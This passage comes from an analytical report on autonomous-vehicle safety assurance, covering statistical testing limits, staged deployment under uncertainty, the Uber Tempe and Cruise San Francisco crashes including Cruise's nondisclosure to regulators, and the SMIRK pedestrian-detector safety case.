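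The main example is automatic emergency braking, which occasionally brakes when there is no hazard and may cause the car behind to run into it. Testers can count the needless braking and estimate how often it would lead to a collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car is close behind in one case in ten, and that its driver fails to stop in time in one in ten of those cases. Then one needless braking in 100 causes a collision. The acceptable rate of needless braking is therefore 100 times the acceptable rate of collisions, so the test can be 100 times shorter. This works only if both fractions are right, and a car that drives itself all the time affects them by how it drives.

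Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. Researchers measure how close each near miss came to a collision, fit a statistical distribution to the closest ones, and extrapolate to actual collisions. Studies of ordinary driving have used this method to obtain collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, with much less driving than a conventional test needs. The results depend heavily on how the researchers measure closeness. Cars can also be tested in chosen scenarios, on a track or in simulation, but nobody has established how many scenarios are enough.

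Betschinske and colleagues found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in every method, and none that could fully replace road testing.

The simplest way to reduce test driving is to accept a lower confidence level. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise in a car without any component failing, does not set a confidence level, and its worked example uses 67%. Raising that to 99% would take about four times as much driving. The "no perfect system" argument more or less recommends lowering confidence in order to test less, but Betschinske and colleagues could not find anyone in the research literature who proposed this, and they warn that doing so without a good justification may count as negligence.

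A company can also lose statistical confidence without noticing. Suppose it plans a test of 275 million miles with no deaths, has one death, and continues to 435 million miles, the distance required for a test that allows one death. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing either test alone. Extending the first test into the second gives the car two chances to pass, which raises the overall probability to about 7.6%.

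Researchers disagree about how much credit to give a car before it has driven at all. The 69 million miles in the previous section assumed an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car met a very strict design goal. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a neutral starting point until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a probability. A researcher who helped rework the RAND figure argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, that including such knowledge is more realistic because nobody would develop a car without many precautions. The researcher also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove.

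### When nobody knows how safe the car is

All these methods try to establish how safe a car is, which *The Enemy of Good* takes as given. Its users enter a safety level, such as 10% safer than human drivers, and the model calculates the effects of deploying the car. In practice a regulator has only a range of possible safety levels, and the bad ones can matter more than their probability alone would indicate.

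Suppose there is an 80% chance that a car has half the human death rate and a 20% chance that it has four times that rate. The car is probably much safer than a human driver. Its expected death rate, as a multiple of the human one, is nevertheless:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2

At the 2013 rate, human drivers would kill about 109 people over 10 billion miles. The expected number for this car is 131, so launching it would cause about 22 more deaths on average, even though it would most likely save 54 lives.

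The result is sensitive to both the regulator's confidence and the bad car's death rate. To break even, the regulator would have to be about 86% sure of having the good car, so evidence that added a few percentage points of confidence could decide whether the launch was worthwhile. If the bad car were only twice as deadly as a human driver, the expected rate would be 0.8 and the launch would look sensible. Much of the value of assurance before launch comes from ruling out the very bad car, which takes far less evidence than measuring exactly how safe the good one is.

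### Starting with a small fleet

A regulator does not have to approve 10 billion miles in one decision. Suppose it allows 50 million miles first, and lets the company expand only if nobody dies. On average this first stage costs about 0.1 lives more than human driving would. What the regulator learns depends on the number of deaths:

| Deaths in the first 50 million miles | Chance of this result | Chance that it is the good car | Expected death rate, human = 1 |
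|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 96% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 22% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8% | 30% | 3.0 |

If the company then drives 10 billion miles only if the first stage passes without a death, the plan saves about 26 lives on average, whereas launching everything at once would have lost an average of 22. The drawback is a 19% chance that the car is good but a death occurs in the first stage anyway, and the regulator then holds it back.

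Injury counts would distinguish the two cars sooner than death counts. If injury rates differ in the same proportion as death rates, the good car would injure about two people in five million miles and the bad one about 15. But a car that has few minor crashes might still crash terribly in rare situations, so that assumption needs checking.

The company also has to keep the records needed to answer the question. When a car brakes hard and no crash follows, the log does not show whether the braking was necessary. As Salako and Muhammad describe, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which depends on a model of how other road users would have behaved.

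For the confidence bootstrapping described earlier, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. A growing fleet covers that distance sooner, so the regulator can control the risk by setting how quickly the company adds cars.

The method works slowly for a car that nobody knows anything about. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer with no initial opinion who has seen T miles without a mishap puts the chance of another t miles without one at T ÷ (T + t). To keep that chance at 90%, each stage can be at most a ninth as long as all the driving before it. A fleet that had driven one million miles would need more than 50 such stages to reach 275 million. Companies can justify larger stages only with other evidence, such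 as design analysis.

Koopman argued in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that relying on mishap-free driving in this way exposes the public to undue risk, and so does releasing software updates in phases. Early miles do provide little evidence about deaths. Koopman would instead build confidence step by step on the safety case. Bishop and colleagues also assume reasonable confidence before deploying the first car, so they and Koopman differ mainly over how much the driving record can add to that confidence.

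Expanding to new conditions weakens the record further. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, an assessor is 90% sure that a new setting is no worse than the old one, and has seen 200 scenarios there without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car from 84% to only about 90%, and adding more from that setting would hardly raise it further.

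### Learning, backlash and consent

Advocates of early deployment can go further than the permissive rule. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra considered allowing cars that are slightly worse than human drivers. If developers learned quickly from having them on the road, the cars might overtake humans sooner and save more lives in total. A fleet of 10,000 could also cover 275 million miles in six weeks. Kalra accepted that allowing such cars would mean more crashes, at least at first. But she also warned that if cars had to be safer than the average driver, companies might make them only as safe as required.

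The learning argument depends on the company fixing failures without introducing worse ones. A fall in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, is weak evidence of this. Zhao and colleagues argue that such trends help with planning but should not be the direct basis for safety decisions.

Public backlash is a reason for caution even for someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible. Kalra told RAND that a major backlash against a crash could stop the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her model leaves out backlash, but the pair of futures allows a rough estimate. A 20-year delay led to 520,000 more deaths, or about 26,000 per year of delay. If a permanent halt would lose all 1.1 million lives, a year of extra safety work would make up for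 the lives lost to delay by reducing the chance of a halt by about 2.4 percentage points.

A death would also weaken the statistical case for the car's safety. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the assessor who needed 69 million miles with no deaths would need about 1.6 billion with one. The method is deliberately severe. It allows for the possibility that a car meeting its design goal would almost never kill anyone, and a single death makes that possibility very unlikely.

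The hardest objection to answer with a model is that early deployment endangers people who never agreed to take part. Kalra pointed out that people accept some danger when they get into a car because they want to travel. That is fair for a robotaxi's passengers, but a cyclist it hits got nothing in return. One could reply that the cyclist never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that people who die because a good car arrived late did not agree to the delay. This reply has some force if the new car is safer for cyclists. RAND's model adds up deaths regardless of who dies, so it cannot show whether risk has shifted from one group to another even if the total falls.

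### When lighter evidence is enough

RAND's argument is persuasive against requiring statistical proof about deaths before the first launch. That proof can come only from a very large amount of driving, and even good cars would often fail to produce it. If other evidence already makes a very bad car unlikely, a regulator can reasonably allow a small fleet after much less driving, provided that someone monitors the fleet closely and can stop it.

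The argument is much weaker when the missing evidence can be gathered without putting anyone at risk. The car in the earlier example had an 80% chance of being good. If a three-month review of its design and test results would catch a bad car nine times in ten and never reject a good one, a car that passed would have about a 98% chance of being good. Its expected death rate would fall from 1.2 to 0.59 times the human rate. The regulator would learn slightly more from this review than it did from 50 million miles without a death.

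If the company planned to drive its 10 billion miles over five years, the review would delay the benefits of a good car by three months, and fewer than three people would die because of the delay. Compared with launching everything at once, the review would improve the average outcome by about 59 lives. A review that took years and rarely caught anything could easily cause more deaths than it prevented, and a regulator should then drop it.

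## Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco: crashes and missing safety work

A review before launch is worth the delay only if it catches problems that would otherwise hurt people. Investigators have examined two crashes closely enough to test this. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco.

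An irreducible failure would remain after the developer had taken every reasonable precaution known at the time. An avoidable failure is one that an established practice would have prevented at reasonable cost. "No system is perfect" fairly describes only irreducible failures. Both kinds can occur within a second or two of each other in the same crash, so separating them requires a detailed timeline.

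### Tempe: the last six seconds

Uber had fitted its own ADS to a Volvo XC90 and was testing it at night on a fixed route. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when a 49-year-old woman walked a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system classified the woman as follows:

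| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
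| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact, but it did not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and its likely goal, which depended on the type of object. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane was expected to continue along that lane, while an unknown object was assigned no goal and treated as stationary. Each time the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded that object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways, even though she was crossing steadily.

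Uber had also not designed its software to account for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

Uber knew that people crossed the road this way. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company trained operators for this hazard on a closed course, with motorized dummies as pedestrians, but left it out of the software's list of goals.

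### Two braking systems that did not brake

The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without trying to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

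Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, which is dangerous with traffic behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with a rule that kept the car from braking hard to reduce the harm from a crash.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had immediately started braking toward 0.71 g, it would have hit the woman at about 23 mph, a speed that pedestrians are much more likely to survive. This estimate assumes no lag in the brakes and the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash.

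The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's cars switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with similar results.

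By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had resolved the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

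It also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they notice failures less often when failures are rare. This operator had completed the route 73 times. Uber's design relied on her to handle emergencies, but about five months before the crash the company had gone from two operators in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked video from the operator-facing cameras. Even so, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

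Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no background in safety management. The NTSB found that an inadequate safety culture led to poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which contributed to the crash. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The state did not require companies to apply if they tested with an operator on board.

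Uber's crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Anyone judging the cars by that record would have blamed other drivers. A reviewer could have quickly found the gap in the software by asking how it handled people crossing between junctions.

Fixing the software did not take long either. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version of the software recognized the woman as a pedestrian, began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact, and avoided her.

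### San Francisco: the first impact and the second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk in San Francisco against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan's human driver hit her at about 22 mph and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car.

Cruise (2024) released two outside reviews of the case, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators. According to Exponent, the woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The robotaxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a human driver would probably have hit her too.

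But a computer can react much faster than that. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. By Exponent's own figures, the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had requested braking within about two seconds of the Nissan's impact, although Exponent thought it might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to that first collision. The system had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

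In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) argues that the Nissan's collision was easy to predict, and that the robotaxi arguably should have been more cautious instead of accelerating toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

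The car's next move is much harder to defend. It stopped within two seconds of hitting the woman, then started moving again. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision and to stay where they were after others. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump with another car in traffic. Here the software had the woman's position wrong and classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

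The robotaxi drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped after one wheel turned at a different speed from the others and the system registered a fault. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the system detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

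Classifying the woman as a pedestrian would not have changed the Cruise car's response, because after a collision its software treated pedestrians and unidentified small objects alike. The software needed a rule to keep the car still until it could rule out a person underneath or someone had checked. Cruise already had remote staff who monitored crashes. According to the company's notes, one of them recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

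### The recall and the missing disclosure

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. The formal version, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), says the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars in the state, on 24 October. One stated reason, as Cruise acknowledged, was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply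 remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a full video of the crash and let it "speak for itself", so nobody pointed out the dragging to the DMV or NHTSA that day. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash. Even after they had the full video, they kept giving journalists a shorter one that ended before the dragging.

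The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. It had not interviewed them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

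The Cruise case shows the risk of deploying first and collecting the evidence later. Cruise noticed the dragging within hours, but it did not tell regulators clearly, and it stopped the whole fleet only after California had suspended its permits.

### Hindsight and rare events

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, so both companies deserve some allowance, Cruise more than Uber. A human driver's error started the sequence of events in Cruise's crash, and police found that driver most at fault. After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the rate was constant, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5%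 and 39%, so Cruise could easily have had no warning from its driving record.

But an event that is rare per mile can still happen often in a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 35 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rates, such a collision would happen between once every three years and three or four times a year.

Judging a company only by what it knew before its crash helps avoid hindsight bias. Uber had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, had caught operators using their phones, and had deliberately disabled the Volvo's automatic braking. The case against Cruise rests on the more general knowledge that a person hit by a car may end up underneath it. Cruise could have planned for that without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash.

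| Causal factor | Was it foreseeable? | Would a known practice have caught it? | Would a better average crash rate excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: wrong and changing labels | Yes | Only in part, since every detector makes mistakes | In part, if such errors are rare and the system can cope with them |
| Uber: lost tracking history, no provision for jaywalkers | Yes | Yes, hazard analysis and track tests | No |
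| Uber: delayed braking, none to soften the impact | Yes, by design | Yes, design review | No |
| Uber: Volvo's braking disabled | Yes, by design | Yes, keeping or fully replacing it | No |
| Uber: one distracted operator | Yes | Yes, a second operator and attention monitoring | No |
| Uber: no safety plan or manager | Yes | Yes, a safety management system | No |
| Cruise: hitting the woman after the Nissan did | Disputed | Disputed | Largely, if no reasonable precaution would have prevented it |
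| Cruise: pulling over with her underneath | Yes, though not the exact sequence | Probably, staying still until someone checks | No |

The answers about average crash rates are normative judgements, and someone who counts only total harm might object to them. If Cruise's cars had injured people half as often as human drivers, that would have been a strong reason to run them. At the injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers injure about 77 people per 100 million miles, so the robotaxis would have injured about 38. By Cruise's estimate, the defect would account for between one and ten serious collisions over that distance. The fleet could therefore have had an excellent average with or without the defect, but fewer people would get hurt without it, so even an average that can justify running the cars does not justify leaving out an easy fix.

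The ALARP rule treats cheap precautions the same way. Koopman similarly writes of negligence that safe drivers "don't get free passes to run red lights".

The objection is stronger for defects that nobody has found yet. A company could search for rare problems forever while people die in ordinary crashes, so at some point it has to stop looking and launch. Reasonable people could disagree about how much testing of unusual collisions was enough for Cruise in San Francisco. In Tempe, however, Uber had already found most of the problems and hadn't dealt with them.

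"No system is perfect" can excuse a detector that occasionally mislabels a pedestrian, and perhaps a car that hits someone thrown in front of it less than a second earlier, but not a company that has no adequate plan for such mistakes. Because some errors are inevitable, the rest of the system has to be able to cope with them, for example by keeping track of an object's past motion or by staying still after hitting someone. The NTSB likewise reasoned that Uber's software was still in development and bound to fail sometimes, so the danger to the public depended on the other safeguards. The inevitability of errors is therefore a reason to do more safety work before launch and to let someone outside the company check it.

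## A pedestrian detector: what quality means for a learned component

Every pedestrian detector makes mistakes, so someone has to decide which mistakes it may make, and how often, before calling it good enough. A group of Swedish researchers and engineers has published a complete safety case for one small detector, with its requirements, training images and test results. Outsiders can see how the group made these decisions and check some of the results.

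### Quality depends on the requirements

The usual definition of quality comes from ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management. The glossary entry *Quality* from ERA, the EU's railway agency, gives the 2015 wording: the "degree to which a set of inherent characteristics of an object fulfils requirements". A requirement can be any need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's page *The definition of Quality as consensually agreed by 2005 (ISO 9000)*. So a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians has high quality if the requirement is 93%, but low quality if the requirement is 99%.

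The definition fits any product because it doesn't specify whose requirements count. Transition Support, a consultancy that has compared the wordings since 1986, calls this question unresolved and notes that the earliest version led people to believe a product was good if it satisfied its producer. For a pedestrian detector, the carmaker or a regulator could set the requirements, but the person crossing the road also has a stake in them and usually gets no say. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard in May 2026.

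ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard, applies the same approach to AI. Its contents list includes characteristics such as robustness, transparency and intervenability, which concerns whether an operator can step in to prevent harm (ISO, 2023). Developers can compare their stated requirements with these characteristics to check whether the requirements are complete (IEC, 2023). A developer who had forgotten robustness would notice, but would still have to decide how robust the detector must be.

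The standard also modifies the definition of functional correctness because machine-learning systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted by arc42, a reference site on software quality). This is the premise of the "no perfect system" argument, and whoever writes the requirements still has to choose a limit on errors. ISO is consulting its members on a second edition.

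### An emergency brake for one pedestrian

The Swedish system, SMIRK, automatically brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe how they built it and argued for its safety. It runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, an open-source neural network that finds objects in images. If the network finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It does this by compressing and reconstructing the image, which works badly for unfamiliar things. Simple rules then check, for example, that the pedestrian is on the ground. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

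The group kept the ODD as small as possible. SMIRK is for single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

The group followed AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components, for its safety case. The method's six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Developers gather evidence at each stage and return to an earlier one when they find a problem.

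Scoping starts from what could go wrong with the whole vehicle, and the group identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can be fatal too, and the driver can do nothing about it.

Missing a pedestrian would be more dangerous in a robotaxi, even with the same detector. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, therefore separates claims about safety from claims about performance. In its example, a detector reads road signs correctly but gets their position wrong, so a car on a motorway might stop abruptly for a sign that applies only to the exit.

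The group then turned the hazards into numerical requirements for the detector, such as an accuracy of 93% within 80 m. They took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it worked for SMIRK. Borrowing a figure this way is reasonable for a demonstration, but a company that puts cars on public roads should be able to show how its figure follows from the risk it has permission to impose.

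### From data to test results

Developers following AMLAS also set requirements for the training and test data. For SMIRK, the images had to match the ODD and show upright pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 m. The box marking each pedestrian could be at most 10% larger than necessary. The group generated the images by running 616 scenarios with each of eight people from the simulator's catalogue.

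They also had to decide what counted as a balanced set of images. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 27% of pedestrians in accidents with vehicles but 12% of those killed. The group based the mix on deaths and then increased the share of women for fairness, so children made up 12.5% of the data. Matching accidents instead would have more than doubled the share of children. The catalogue also limited the mix, since all its children were boys and all its road workers were men.

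Three of the eight people, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, appeared in the training data. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the developers chose the minimum score for a detection to count as a pedestrian. A lower cut-off would find more pedestrians but also cause more false alarms.

For verification, engineers who had taken no part in developing the network tested it on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker and some simple shapes that SMIRK should ignore. The results were:

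| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

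The component also met its requirements for speed and for locating pedestrians, and the engineers concluded that it had met every requirement. That conclusion is doubtful for one of them, the requirement that at least 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss. This allows 1% of sequences to have more misses, but the test allowed 3%. SMIRK's figure was 2.3%, so it passed the test without meeting the written requirement.

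The percentages also depend on what the engineers divide by. The 94.4% figure is a share of all images within 80 m, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only about 96.3%. Of the images that contained a pedestrian, the component got 98.0% right.

The group counted a detection as correct if the box drawn by the network and the true box shared at least half of the area they covered together. A distant child takes up only a few pixels, so a slightly misplaced box around a real child can count as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. The group therefore distinguished false positives in the network from "ghost braking" by the car.

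To test the whole system, the engineers ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the earliest possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian was 20 m away and ran toward the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h. The detector worked correctly, but the car barely slowed down before a collision that could have killed the person.

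SMIRK braked correctly in 25 more runs with small random changes. Even if all 50 runs were a random sample of emergencies in its ODD, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of such emergencies.

The partner companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and legal discussions can stall such projects completely. Borg and colleagues therefore removed most of the information about which partner contributed what, and accepted that this weakened their work. A company with cars on the road would need someone to take responsibility for the evidence.

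### An average can hide a badly served group

Suppose a detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in a test with 10,000 of them, so it misses 100. If 500 of the pedestrians use wheelchairs and 80 of the misses are among them, the result looks like this:

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 500 | 80 | 84% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

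The detector is about 76 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as anyone else, but the total doesn't show this. A requirement of 93% would help even less, because a detector that missed every wheelchair user and nobody else would find 95% of the pedestrians and pass.

SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people. They exclude anyone sitting or lying on the road, which would rule out a wheelchair user or someone another car had knocked down, like the woman the Cruise robotaxi dragged.

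The engineers examined several groups separately, by distance, walking speed, sex and age, and also people partly cut off by the edge of the image. The network found 97.9% of pedestrians overall but only 84% of those partly cut off. Adding the anomaly detector lowered the 84% to 78%. People partly hidden behind parked cars might be even harder to detect, but SMIRK's ODD has no parked cars.

Borg and colleagues considered children the most troublesome group, and showed that the component met its main requirements for children within range. Judging by their published figures, the component had a worse problem with the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of images in which the component missed him from 54 to 2,600, compared with a rise from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman.

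Nearly all of SMIRK's misses of the construction worker happened within 50 m. Each of the three people appears in about 29,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, which it met easily on average. A likely reason is that the anomaly detector rejects whatever looks unlike the training data, which contained no construction workers. SMIRK still braked in time in all four scenario tests that included him, so it is unclear how many collisions the misses would cause.

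The anomaly detector also shows why different errors need different weights. Within 80 m, it removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses. If every image counted equally, that would be worthwhile only if a false positive were at least nine times as bad as a miss. The real ratio depends on how often cars encounter confusing objects and what happens after each kind of error. Someone still has to decide how to weigh an injured pedestrian against a passenger hurt by needless braking.

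### Misses come in runs

A miss rate of 7% per image sounds harmless for a camera that takes ten images a second, because the next image gives the detector another chance. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be:

0.07<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1 in 600,000

But successive images are nearly identical. Whatever made the detector miss someone, such as unusual clothing or a dark background, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after each miss the chance of missing the person again is 80%. The chance of five misses in a row is then:

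0.07 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.029, or about 1 in 35

In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 7% of people in every image and never misses anyone else. The miss rate per image is still 7%, and the chance of missing a person five times in a row is also 7%. At 70 km/h, a car travels almost 10 m in the half second that five images take.

SMIRK's results show the same pattern. The complete component missed pedestrians in about 2% of images within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more of them. The actual figure was 2.3%, about six times as high.

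One of SMIRK's rules makes long runs of misses more likely. Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system treats it as an anomaly from then on. The group could justify this because only one object is ever present in the ODD. But if the anomaly detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian once, SMIRK can no longer brake for that person, whatever later images show.

Such errors can last a long time. Uber's detector in Tempe tracked a woman for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. A requirement that limits consecutive misses, or misses per encounter, is therefore more informative than one that limits the miss rate per image. SMIRK's requirement on five-image sequences partly does this, but it covers only half a second at a time.

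### The gap between the test and the road

Test results can also be misleading because the test differs from real driving. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, define assurance uncertainty as a lack of confidence that a safety argument is complete and valid. One form of it is not knowing how far the failure rate estimated from tests is from the rate on the road. In simplified form, the actual rate adds up, over all driving conditions:

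share of real driving in that condition × failure rate in that condition

The estimated rate uses the shares in the test data instead. Suppose that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 10% when the sun is low. If low sun makes up 5% of the test images but 20% of encounters on the road, then:

estimated miss rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

actual miss rate = 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

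More test images with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of images, but not for the possibility that the mix is wrong.

Burton and Herd rank these uncertainties on a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The lower levels cover random variation and statistical confidence, which engineers can express in numbers. Doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant ranks above these. The top level is doubt about whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what evidence to collect, and there engineers have to rely largely on judgement.

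Their analysis of a pedestrian detector finds severe uncertainty near the start, because nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like. Someone might be carrying a mattress or wearing a carnival costume. As one remedy, they suggest simplifying the task by requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. A wrong label could then cause a crash in fewer ways, but the car would still have to predict where the obstacle was going, which Uber's software failed to do.

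They also suggest relaxing the ODD limits in stages, much as confidence bootstrapping gradually increases the amount of driving, and restricting or withdrawing the system if experience contradicts the safety argument. The car-safety standard ISO 21448 has a similar aim. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* explains that engineers applying it sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. Breaking down SMIRK's results by person makes the construction worker a known hazard instead of an unknown one.

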